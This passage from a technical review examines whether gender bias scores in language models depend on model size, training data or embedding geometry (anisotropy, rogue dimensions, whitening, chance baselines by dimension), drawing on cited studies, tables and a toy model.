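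The gender test used the absolute value of the log-probability bias score for 28 occupations, so a higher value means a stronger bias toward either gender. In models trained on Wikipedia, the median bias and the spread between occupations rose slightly with model size. Bias seemed to fall with size in models trained on Common Crawl and had no consistent trend in those trained on the mixture.

They also had the models complete sentences about some 50 identity groups, such as Muslim, elderly and gay people, and used a classifier to rate how negative the completions were. Finally, they trained every model further to recognise toxic comments and measured its false positive rate for each group, which is the share of harmless sentences about that group it wrongly flagged.

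| Measure | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between "he" and "she" | Slight rise with size | Apparent fall | No consistent trend |
| Negative sentiment | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| False positive rate | Fall | Fall | Fall |

Only the gender result suggests that the direction of the trend depends on the training text. For sentiment, negativity rose with size on all three corpora, though the text seems to have affected how negative the models were. Common Crawl is more negative than Wikipedia about most of the groups, and so were the models trained on it.

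The fall in false positives may have little to do with associations, because a better classifier makes fewer mistakes of every kind. Ali and colleagues also suggest that larger models rely less on shortcuts, such as treating the name of a group as a sign of toxicity. But "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" had unusually high false positive rates at every size. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the further training data, where these words probably appear more often in toxic sentences.

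### Do word counts explain the gender result?

To find out why the gender trends differed, Ali and colleagues counted how often each occupation appeared with masculine and feminine pronouns in the two corpora. They converted the difference into a z-score, which is positive if the pairing is more typical of Common Crawl and negative if it is more typical of Wikipedia. They list the ten occupations with the largest differences, which gives 20 scores, and mark five as significant. These are the five, from the largest difference to the smallest:

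| Pairing | More typical of | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| "Professor" with masculine pronouns | Wikipedia | −4.14 |
| "Teacher" with masculine pronouns | Wikipedia | −3.37 |
| "Nurse" with feminine pronouns | Common Crawl | 2.87 |
| "Teacher" with feminine pronouns | Common Crawl | 2.47 |
| "Model" with feminine pronouns | Wikipedia | −1.64 |

The score for "model" is just short of the paper's threshold of 1.645. The five scores that pass are also about as many as chance would produce. The threshold allows 5% false positives in one direction, but the paper applies it in both, which makes 10%. If the paper compared all 28 occupations, it had 56 scores, and five or six should pass by chance. A threshold that allows for 56 comparisons would be about 3.3, and only the masculine scores for "professor" and "teacher" exceed it.

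The significant scores don't all fit the explanation either. Wikipedia links professors more strongly with men and models more strongly with women, as expected if it contains more stereotypes. But Common Crawl links nurses and teachers more strongly with women.

All ten masculine scores are negative, so masculine pronouns seem to be more common around occupations in Wikipedia. Ali and colleagues connect this with Wikipedia's biographies, a large majority of which are about men. However, the log-probability score subtracts the model's general preference for "he", so a general surplus of men should not raise it. Wikipedia could explain the result only if it had larger differences between occupations, and these counts do not show that it does.

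### Holding width fixed

Comparing the four models partly tests whether width is responsible. BERT-mini and BERT-small differ only in width, while BERT-small and BERT-medium differ only in depth. If width alone caused the rise on Wikipedia, the gap should grow from mini to small and stay level from small to medium. Ali and colleagues plot the gaps without giving a number for each model, and they describe the rise only as slight, so it is unclear from their results which step it came from.

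Comparing corpora is more useful here because each of the four models has the same width, depth and parameter count whether it is trained on Wikipedia or Common Crawl. If the gap really rises with size on one corpus and falls on the other, neither width nor parameter count alone can determine the direction.

### Short training and single runs

The two trends may not be real. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that 8,000 steps is very short for training, and stopping that early may affect the sizes differently. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer steps to reach the same loss, so BERT-base was probably further along than BERT-mini when training stopped. Some of the apparent effect of size could come from this difference in progress.

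Chance is a bigger concern, because Ali and colleagues report only one model for each combination of size and corpus. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) compared five training runs of BERT that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They measured the ratio of "he" to "she" for 923 professions, and the results of any two runs correlated at only about 0.60. The ratios also kept changing in the second half of RoBERTa's training, long after the loss had levelled off. Even the profession whose ratio varied least had a standard deviation of 21% of its mean.

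Averaging over 28 occupations removes only some of this noise. Tang and Jiang estimated the prior, the model's preference for "he" when the occupation is hidden, from a single template and found that it varied a great deal between runs. Every occupation's score uses the same prior, so an error in it shifts all 28 scores together. When the scores' signs are ignored, such a shift can look like a general increase in bias. Ali and colleagues used several templates, which should help, but a slight trend over four single runs is still weak evidence.

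A comparison of Pythia models has the same problem. These models have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their developers trained one set on a corpus and another on the same corpus with duplicate documents removed. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) reports fairness scores for the models on several sets of sentences, where a higher score is fairer.

| Test set | Original text, 70M | Original text, 410M | Deduplicated, 70M | Deduplicated, 410M |
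|---|---|---|---|---|
| USE-5 | 21.1 | 28.7 | 27.3 | 11.9 |
| USE-10 | 18.3 | 15.1 | 24.9 | 15.6 |
| USE-20 | 18.2 | 27.9 | 22.7 | 22.7 |

On USE-5, the larger model is fairer with the original text and much less fair with the deduplicated text, but on USE-10 it is less fair with both. The view that training data decide the effect of size therefore seems to have strong support only on USE-5. The deduplicated models also show no steady trend at larger sizes, and the 12-billion-parameter model scores 19.9 on USE-5. One run per model is too few to separate an effect of the text from chance.

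### Changing the text and keeping the model

There is better evidence that the training text affects bias at a given size. In an experiment in *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced these models, researchers swapped gendered pronouns in the training text of models of several sizes. Measured bias fell, with no major loss of accuracy in predicting the last word of a passage.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained a BERT-like model on a small corpus of about 100 million words. They then added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contained a gendered term, which made the corpus 59% larger. The model trained on this balanced text was clearly less biased. Adding the same number of random duplicate sentences reduced bias only a little, so most of the effect came from the balancing. However, their bias score averages two general stereotype tests and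 covers more than gender.

Ordinary changes to the training text have less predictable effects. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different selection of text. It used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a similar test that uses pairs of sentences and is scored in the same way. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores on both tests closer to 50%, which means no preference. Mixing two large corpora in five proportions gave overall StereoSet scores between 61.0% and 63.5%, with no clear trend as the proportions changed.

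The differences between the five mixtures may be mostly noise. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, and the standard deviation of their StereoSet scores was 0.84 points. With that much variation, the scores of five models trained on identical text would typically span about 2 points, not much less than the 2.5 points spanned by the five mixtures. Apart from the pronoun swap in Pythia, each of these experiments changed the text at only one model size, so they cannot show whether the effect of the text depends on size.

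### How closely models follow their text

The idea that larger models follow their training text more closely assumes that bias comes from patterns in the text and that models don't already match those patterns fully. Yahia and colleagues tested the first assumption. For each test sentence, they compared how often the stereotypical word and its alternative appear near the group's name in the training text. Before training, the difference was unrelated to the preferences of the two models they followed, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was consistently positive, even after they controlled for word frequency and sentence length.

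It is less clear that larger models are more biased because they predict text better. OLMo 2 1B scored 56.9% on the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs before any training, which shows that 50% is not a reliable baseline. It scored 64.7% at step 36,000 and the same at the end, after 1.9 million steps. Between those two points, its score on the last-word test rose from 0.12 to 0.21, so it became much better at predicting text without becoming more stereotyped on CrowS-Pairs. If better prediction made models more biased, we would expect some increase in the CrowS-Pairs score too. However, CrowS-Pairs only records which sentence in each pair a model prefers, so it could miss a preference that grew stronger.

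Models can also be more biased than their training text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted gendered words near 220 occupations in the training corpus of OLMo 7B, an earlier model in the same series, and in text the model wrote. The average occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even split between men and women in the corpus, and 35 points away in the model's text. Some of this difference may come from the counting, because they discarded generated texts that mentioned both genders, while a sentence in the corpus could count towards both. If the rest is real, a model with 7 billion parameters still overstates the associations in its training text, and matching that text more closely would make it less biased.

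After pretraining, counts of gendered words in the training data can be a poor guide to a model's gender bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* examines the examples used to turn OLMo 3 into a chat model. They contain only 7.7% more female than male words, and they mostly describe the study's 15 occupations as male. Yet after training on them, the model was much more likely to treat a character as a woman. The paper concludes that the surplus of female words is too small to explain the change.

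The training task matters as well. Weller and colleagues trained their encoders and decoders on the same text, so the text cannot explain why male pronouns declined more steadily with model size in the decoders.

### Evidence from vectors

All of these results come from predictions or generated text, so they do not show whether training data also determine how vector-based gender scores change with size. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) followed the vectors of a Dutch BERT model during pretraining. At intervals, they trained a linear classifier to separate male from female words and used it to define a gender direction. The two groups became clearly separable after about 20 epochs (passes through the training text).

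Klein and colleagues then measured the vectors for professions in sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The vector for "loodgieter" should lean female here, but when the pronoun clashed with a profession's stereotype, the profession's vector often did not match the pronoun. In those cases, the associations the model had learned from its training text outweighed the pronoun. They trained only one size of model, and a larger one might make better use of the pronoun.

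Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, come closest to comparing the effects of data and size on vector scores. They applied 26 WEAT-style association tests to 131 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The versions covered 26 datasets and 55 architectures in a variety of sizes, and the training data predicted how biased a model was. Datasets that developers had filtered in sophisticated ways to improve performance tended to produce more bias. This supports the view that data matter for vector scores too, although the tests cover more than gender and many involve images. The study also used existing models, so size and data did not vary independently, whereas they did in the experiment by Ali and colleagues.

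## The view that the shape of the embedding space drives the scores

The CLIP models that Ghate and colleagues compared differed in training data and size, and probably also in the shape of their vector spaces. Shape matters because gender polarity, direct bias, WEAT and MAC all depend on cosines. If one model's vectors lie closer together than another's, the two models can get different scores even when their gender associations are equally strong. Shape could therefore explain much of the pattern in vector scores, but not the trends in scores computed from predictions.

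### Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

The vectors of most transformers lie in a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. Ethayarajh (2019) measured this anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, and found that the vectors of almost any two words in the last layer of GPT-2 point in nearly the same direction.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the effect to a handful of coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

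$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u_1v_1}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}+\frac{u_2v_2}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}+\dots+\frac{u_dv_d}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so it is possible to calculate how much of the average cosine comes from each coordinate. "All Bark and No Bite" does this for 500,000 random pairs of words or word fragments from Wikipedia. In all four transformers tested, one to three "rogue dimensions" supplied most of the total. One coordinate in the last layer of XLNet averages 180, while the other 767 average about −0.08.

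A rogue dimension that is large but nearly constant raises every cosine without changing the ranking of word pairs, while one that varies a lot from word to word also changes which words look similar. To distinguish these cases, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the three most influential coordinates and calculated how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining coordinates could explain.

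| Model and layer | Width | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 768 | 0.885 | 0.763 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 768 | 0.506 | 0.884 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 768 | 0.745 | 0.663 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 768 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.150 |
| word2vec | 300 | 0.130 | 0.031 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 300 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.954 |

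In layer 11 of BERT, cosine similarity depends almost entirely on one of the 768 coordinates. Word2vec and GloVe hardly have this problem, so differences between their bias scores and BERT's partly reflect the shapes of the embedding spaces.

The coordinates that contribute most to cosine similarity are not the ones that most affect the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In every model, ranking coordinates by this change gave a different order from ranking them by their contribution to cosine similarity, though the difference was smaller in BERT's last layer. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity, called rogue dimensions, were strongly related to a word's position in the text and to punctuation. A raw cosine between "nurse" and "she" may therefore depend largely on features unrelated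 to the meaning of either word.

### Whether anisotropy changes with size or width

Anisotropy changes with model size, but the direction depends on the model family. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, found average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 in GPT-2 small but only 0.18 to 0.49 in GPT-2 XL. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report that the average in BLOOM, a multilingual family, rises from 0.86 at 560 million parameters to 0.95 at 7.1 billion.

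Models from other families also differ widely. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports averages of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model but 0.8 for a Pythia model. These figures depend partly on what researchers sample. CodeLlama is a Llama model trained further on code, yet *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found an average of at least 0.74 in every layer, perhaps because pieces of code have more in common with each other than prompts do.

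An average cosine also hides how the vectors spread around their common direction. Holmström and colleagues counted how many directions hold 98% of the variance, with 2 as the lowest count their method allows. They counted at the layer where different languages overlapped most. These are some of their 21 models:

| Model | Parameters | Width | Directions holding 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
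| BLOOM | 560 million | 1,024 | 20 |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | 2,048 | 2 |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 4,096 | 2 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 1,024 | 2 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 4,096 | 2 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 1,753 |
| OPT | 6.7 billion | 4,096 | 3,477 |
| XGLM | 1.7 billion | 2,048 | 1,713 |
| XGLM | 4.5 billion | 2,048 | 1,702 |
| XGLM | 7.5 billion | 4,096 | 3,306 |

Models with a width of 2,048 have anywhere from 2 to 1,753 directions, so width does not determine the number. Within XGLM, though, the number rises with width and changes little with parameter count, staying at about 1,700 from 1.7 to 4.5 billion parameters and then nearly doubling when the width doubles. Later training can also change it. The smallest BLOOM model drops from 20 directions to 2 after it is trained to follow instructions, with its size and width unchanged.

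OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same width and the same average cosine similarity, 0.99, but OPT's vectors vary in 3,477 directions around a large common part, while nearly all the variation in Qwen3's vectors lies in 2. Holmström and colleagues used sentences in ten languages and did not measure gender, but this difference is important for gender scores.

It is unclear why the families differ so much. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found anisotropy even in models that read characters, images or sound, so one proposed explanation, that training text contains many rare words, may not fully account for it. The paper links anisotropy to attention itself, which becomes anisotropic when training pushes it to concentrate sharply on a few inputs.

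### A toy model of a shared component

A simple model shows what a large common part does to each gender score. Suppose every word's vector is the sum of two parts at right angles to each other. One part is the same for all words and has squared length $M$. The other is the word's own and has length 1. If two words have the own parts $x$ and $y$, the shared parts add $M$ to the numerator of the cosine, the own parts add $x\cdot y$, and the cross terms are zero. Each whole vector has squared length $M+1$, so:

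$$\cos=\frac{M+x\cdot y}{M+1}$$

With $M=39$, two unrelated words ($x\cdot y=0$) have a cosine of 39/40, or 0.975, which is about the level in GPT-2 small. If the own part of "engineer" is 0.20 more similar to that of "he" than to that of "she", the word's cosines with the two pronouns differ by only 0.20/40, or 0.005.

Polarity shrinks less, because subtracting "she" from "he" cancels the shared part and leaves the gender direction unchanged. Only the occupation's vector gets longer, from 1 to $\sqrt{40}$, so its polarity falls by a factor of 6.3.

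The WEAT effect size does not change at all, because every association shrinks by the same factor of 40. Applied to the four occupations from the worked example, after scaling every word's own part to length 1, the shared part has these effects:

| Score | No shared part | $M=39$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of "engineer" | 0.333 | 0.053 | 6.3 times |
| Direct bias | 0.294 | 0.046 | 6.3 times |
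| Association of "engineer" | 0.400 | 0.010 | 40 times |
| MAC | 0.603 | 0.015 | 40 times |
| WEAT effect size | 1.94 | 1.94 | None |

The model now looks almost neutral by direct bias but strongly biased by MAC, where values near 1 are supposed to mean little bias. Even completely unrelated words would get a MAC of 0.025 in this space, the same score RoBERTa-base gets in one debiasing experiment.

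The model also gives a rough estimate of how much anisotropy could distort a comparison of sizes. If the average cosine between unrelated words is $c$, polarity shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1/(1-c)}$. That factor is 7.1 for GPT-2 small, taking $c$ as 0.98, and 1.2 for GPT-2 XL, with $c$ as 0.35. With identical gender associations, the larger model would have polarities nearly six times as high. In BLOOM the factor rises from 2.7 in the smallest model to 4.5 in the largest, so polarities would fall by 40%. A researcher could conclude that size increases bias in GPT-2 and reduces it in BLOOM when the associations had not changed in either. Real vectors are less regular than the model assumes, and width separately affects chance cosines, but a gap this large is a good reason not to compare raw polarities between models.

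Two simple corrections remove the distortion in the toy model. The first subtracts the average vector from every word's vector, as *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* does, which removes the shared part directly. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) instead subtracts each model's average cosine for unrelated questions, which exceeds 0.90 in several Qwen models. Dividing the result by $1-c$ then recovers $x\cdot y$ exactly.

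### What the formal criticisms add

Single-word associations are not comparable between models, even without a shared component. Schröder and colleagues show that a word's association is its polarity multiplied by the distance between the average "he"-type and "she"-type vectors, and this distance differs from model to model. In the toy model, the polarity and the distance each shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{40}$, so the association shrinks by a factor of 40.

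The WEAT effect size has been proven to lie between −2 and 2, and it reaches those limits when all the words within each target set have the same association. A model can therefore get a higher effect size because its occupations vary less within each set, even if the gap between the sets is no larger. If every word in both sets has the same association, the standard deviation is zero and the effect size is undefined, so a perfectly neutral model would get no score instead of the zero one would want.

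Direct bias has a different weakness, which rogue dimensions could make worse. Schröder and colleagues construct a two-dimensional case in which the principal component does not capture gender at all. For a simple example, suppose two male words are at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their female counterparts are at (1, −2) and (1, 2). The male words average (−1, 0) and the female words (1, 0), so the groups differ horizontally. But the words vary more vertically, so the principal component is vertical. An occupation at (0, 1) is equally similar to both groups, yet its direct bias is the maximum, 1. An occupation at (1, 0) has the largest possible difference in similarity in favour of the female words, yet its direct bias is 0.

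Taking the difference between paired "he" and "she" words removes any component that all words share, so such a component would not explain the bias scores. A coordinate that varies strongly from word to word could explain them, because it may differ between the two words in a pair for reasons unrelated to gender.

### When the effect size loses its protection

A shared component does not affect the effect size only because it is the same for every word. Suppose the vectors for the four occupations and the two pronouns have one more coordinate, which follows a property unrelated to gender, such as how often a word begins a sentence. It is 0.6 for "he", "nurse" and "librarian", and −0.6 for "she", "engineer" and "pilot". All the vectors still have equal length, and the new coordinate is smaller in magnitude than each word's own part.

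It adds 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, to the numerator of the cosine between "nurse" and "he", and subtracts 0.36 from the numerator for "nurse" and "she". Before division by the squared length, the association of "nurse" rises by 0.72 and that of "engineer" falls by 0.72. The effect size goes from 1.94 to −1.95. By this measure, "engineer" and "pilot" are now stereotypically female, although no word's gender component has changed.

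This happens only if the coordinate differs both between the attribute words and between the target sets. If "he" and "she" had the same value, that value would cancel within each association. If all four occupations had the same value, it would raise or lower every association equally, without changing the effect size. So the distortion depends on the word lists as well as the model, and it can make one WEAT badly wrong without affecting another on the same vectors.

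Wolfe and colleagues designed ML-EAT partly to expose cases where cosines are unreliable. It reports the usual effect size, then a separate effect size for each target set, and finally the association between each target set and each attribute set. An average cosine close to 1 at this last level is a sign of this problem. On three gender tests, GPT-2 small had effect sizes of 0.08, −0.17 and −0.44, compared with 1.17, 0.19 and 0.33 for GPT-2 XL. Judging by the effect sizes alone, the larger model seems to have learned more stereotypes. Given the cosines, though, both models may contain the associations, with the geometry of the small model's embedding space making them hard to measure. The two models differ in size, width and anisotropy, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

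A high average cosine is an imperfect warning, however, because it would flag OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B equally. In the toy model, only a space like Qwen3-8B's risks distorting an effect size. The component that OPT-6.7B's vectors share mostly cancels, whereas word lists could easily differ along the two directions that hold nearly all of Qwen3-8B's variance. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting the number of effective directions along with the average cosine, and that advice applies equally well to gender tests.

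### Whitening the vectors before the test

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tried to correct the geometry before measuring bias. Their method, whitening, uses a large sample of a model's vectors to calculate the average vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the coordinates vary and how far they vary together. It then transforms each vector $x$:

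$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Subtracting $\mu$ removes the shared component. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ divides the vector's extent in each independent direction by the standard deviation there, so a direction with variance 100 shrinks by a factor of 10 and one with variance 0.01 grows by the same factor. The transformed sample has variance 1 in every direction. Many transformations achieve this, and Ono and colleagues chose ZCA, the one that moves the vectors least on average. They first added 0.001 to every variance to limit how much directions with almost no variance would grow.

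The study applied all ten original WEATs to seven models. Two were static, GloVe with 100 dimensions and word2vec with 300. Three were contextual, BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 small, and for these each word's last-layer vectors were averaged over up to 20 sentences. The other two were SimCSE versions of BERT and RoBERTa, whose further training spreads the vectors out more evenly.

Before whitening, the average cosine was 0.059 in word2vec, 0.192 in GloVe, 0.821 in BERT, 0.954 in RoBERTa and 0.997 in GPT-2. The last three all have a width of 768, so width cannot explain the differences among them. The study also does not compare widths within a model family. Its average for GloVe is higher than the 0.104 that Timkey and van Schijndel found with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, but differences in sampling could explain that gap. Its average for word2vec is lower than theirs by just as much,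 even though both studies used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors.

Whitening reduced the average cosine to 0.04 or less in every model. Of the 70 combinations of model and test, 22 (31%) changed significance at the 5% level. Twelve results stopped being significant, eight of them in tests on race. Ten became significant, four of them in tests of whether flowers and musical instruments are more closely associated with pleasant words than insects and weapons are. Anisotropy therefore doesn't push scores consistently up or down, and a raw score can't be treated as an upper or lower limit on bias.

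### The gender tests

These are the effect sizes before and after whitening for the three gender tests, with † marking significant results. The career test uses male and female names, and the other two use words such as "he" and "she".

| Model | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.72† → 1.63† | 1.28† → 1.27† | 1.09† → 0.94† |
| word2vec | 1.89† → 1.81† | 0.97† → 0.09 | 1.14† → 0.59 |
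| GPT-2 small | 0.30 → 0.59 | −0.58 → 0.69 | −0.54 → 0.81 |
| BERT-base | 0.99† → 1.21† | 1.54† → 1.51† | 0.48 → 1.15† |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.44† → 1.17† | 0.03 → 0.68 | −0.28 → 0.50 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 1.55† → 1.12† | 0.47 → 1.18† | 0.59 → 0.98† |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 1.61† → 0.99† | 0.10 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.70 |

Whitening changed the statistical significance of five of the 21 results, two in word2vec, two in SimCSE-BERT and one in BERT. On the science and arts test, the raw scores range from −0.54 to 1.14, so some models appear to reverse the stereotype. After whitening, they range from 0.50 to 1.15, and all 21 scores in the table are positive. Much of the apparent disagreement between models on this test could therefore come from the geometry of the embedding space. The career test is the most stable, as none of its results changed significance.

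GPT-2's scores on mathematics and science switch from negative to positive after whitening, and Ono and colleagues take this as a sign that severe anisotropy can reverse an association. This evidence is weak because neither score was significant before or after whitening, and each test has only eight words per set. The test on instruments and weapons is a clearer case, with GPT-2's score rising from −0.87 to 1.05. The study counts the first score as non-significant because its permutation test detects only positive effects. But the p-value is 0.9993, so almost every random reassignment of the words gave a higher result, and the raw vectors do associate weapons with pleasant words.

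The average cosine is a poor predictor of which results whitening changes. Whitening altered significance in five of ten tests for GPT-2 and BERT but in only one for RoBERTa, whose average cosine is 0.954. It altered three for word2vec, which has the lowest average cosine. The toy model would predict some mismatch, since a shared component does not change the effect size. Whether whitening changes a result depends on how the high-variance directions line up with the words in that test.

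### Whether whitening creates or erases associations

Whitening reduced the word2vec effect size for mathematics and arts from 0.97 to 0.09, even though the vectors were already close to isotropic and needed little correction. The raw score may have been an artefact, but whitening shrinks every high-variance direction, whatever the reason for the variance. If gender is one of the main ways in which words differ in the training text, some of the variance along the gender direction is real information about gender, and whitening reduces its weight. Whitening can also create associations, because it enlarges directions in which the vectors barely vary, and some of those may contain mostly noise.

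Ono and colleagues checked for damage by comparing cosine similarities with human similarity ratings. The figures are rank correlations with the ratings for two sets of word pairs and one set of sentence pairs.

| Model | WordSim-353 (words) | SimLex-999 (words) | STS-B (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.097 → 0.411 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.266 → 0.457 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
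| BERT-base | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.412 → 0.465 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| GloVe | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.297 → 0.380 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| word2vec | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.441 → 0.469 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

For GPT-2 this is a strong argument for whitening. The raw cosines contained very little information about meaning, so there is no reason to trust a gender score based on them. For word2vec, two of the three correlations fell slightly and one rose slightly, so the ratings give no reason to prefer 0.09 to 0.97. The SimCSE models are similar, with no significant change on words and lower scores on sentences. Better agreement on general similarity also doesn't guarantee a better measure of gender, which is a small part of what the ratings capture.

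Holmström and colleagues provide indirect support for giving more weight to low-variance directions. In BLOOM models above a billion parameters and in Qwen3, a classifier given only the few dominant directions of certain middle layers did no better than chance at identifying which language a word came from. A classifier given only the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. They did not test gender, but if gender information is distributed similarly, whitened cosines would capture it, while raw cosines would largely miss it.

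Two findings could support the objection that anisotropy does not need correcting, but both concern how well a model works. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) describes an earlier evaluation in which methods for reducing anisotropy brought no significant improvement on practical tasks. In the comparison by Holmström and colleagues, the most anisotropic model families, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the best at transferring skills between languages. A model can work well with vectors that are unsuitable for cosines, particularly if, as Timkey and van Schijndel found, its predictions do not depend mainly on the coordinates that dominate the cosines.

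Whether the raw or the whitened score is right depends partly on how people use the vectors. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, point out that some applications, such as grouping documents, work directly with cosines. If a search engine ranks results by raw cosine, a bias in those cosines affects its users, even if it comes from a rogue dimension. A whitened score would be based on different cosines from the ones the search engine uses. The raw score has no such advantage for questions about what a model has learned.

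Whitened scores also depend on choices that Ono and colleagues acknowledge they did not vary, including the sample of Wikipedia text and the constant of 0.001. For the contextual models, they also estimated the covariance from sentences but applied it to averaged vectors for single words. If those two kinds of vector spread out differently, the whitened word vectors will not have equal variance in every direction. Ono and colleagues recommend publishing raw and whitened scores together, which at least lets readers see when a conclusion depends on the geometry.

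Deciding which of the two is closer to the truth requires a model whose associations are known in advance. Schröder and colleagues retrained BERT on deliberately biased text so that they could evaluate scores against a known bias. Applying whitening to the vectors of such models would show whether whitening recovers the associations they added and whether it also finds others.

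## What changing the number of dimensions does to bias scores

Whitening doesn't change the number of coordinates, so it cannot show how width alone affects a gender score. Width matters even for vectors that contain no information. Two random directions in a plane often have a cosine of 0.7, but in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine near 0. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, call this folklore and work out its exact form.

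### The chance baseline

Suppose an occupation's vector points in a random direction. If we rotate the space so that the gender direction lies along the first axis, and scale the vector to length 1, its polarity is simply its first coordinate. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average polarity is 0 and its standard deviation is:

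$$\text{SD}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the same variance and uses it as a baseline for comparing embeddings. Direct bias ignores signs, so its baseline is the average absolute cosine, which is about 0.8 times the standard deviation.

| Width $d$ | Standard deviation | Average absolute cosine | A polarity of 0.05, in standard deviations |
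|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.046 | 0.9 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 1.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 1.6 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 3.2 |

A polarity of 0.05 could easily arise by chance at 300 dimensions but is hard to attribute to chance at 4,096. Polarity can therefore fall as the number of dimensions grows, while the evidence for a real association gets stronger. For example, a polarity of 0.03 at 4,096 dimensions is less likely to arise by chance than one of 0.05 at 300.

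This also gives a baseline for the direct bias of 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for 327 occupations in 300 dimensions. Random directions would average 0.046, so the measured bias is about 1.7 times what chance would produce. Lists of the most gendered occupations need a higher baseline, because the most extreme of 327 random directions would typically have a polarity of about 0.17.

### Effective dimension

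The formula assumes that vectors spread evenly through all $d$ dimensions, and real ones don't. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, two unrelated words can differ only in those few ways, and their cosines vary as much as they would in a much smaller space. One measure of this is the participation ratio, computed from the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ along the principal components:

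$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_d^2}$$

The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $d$ if all the variances are the same and 1 if a single direction holds all the variance. Uneven variances lower it quickly. If one of 768 directions holds half the variance and the rest share the other half equally, the effective dimension is only about 4. For centred vectors of similar length, the average squared cosine between two random words is about $1/d_{\text{eff}}$, so the chance baseline becomes $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that a participation ratio on centred vectors measures the shape of their spread, not their shared mean. The effective dimension therefore doesn't capture the shared component in the earlier toy model, which has to be handled separately.

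Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, found effective dimensions of 15.7, 16.6 and 16.3 in three text-embedding models with widths of 384, 768 and 1,024. With these values, the chance baseline would be about 0.25 in all three models, regardless of width. But the estimates are suspiciously low and similar. Just 17 or 18 components accounted for 95% of the variance in each model, so the variance must be fairly even across those components and then drop sharply. That may reflect the sampled texts more than the models.

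Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, used 10,000 varied texts from Wikipedia. They report IsoScore, a measure of how evenly vectors spread, which is the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1: $(d_{\text{eff}}-1)/(d-1)$. Reversing the formula gives these effective dimensions:

| Model and prompt | Width | Effective dimension | Baseline from width | Baseline from effective dimension |
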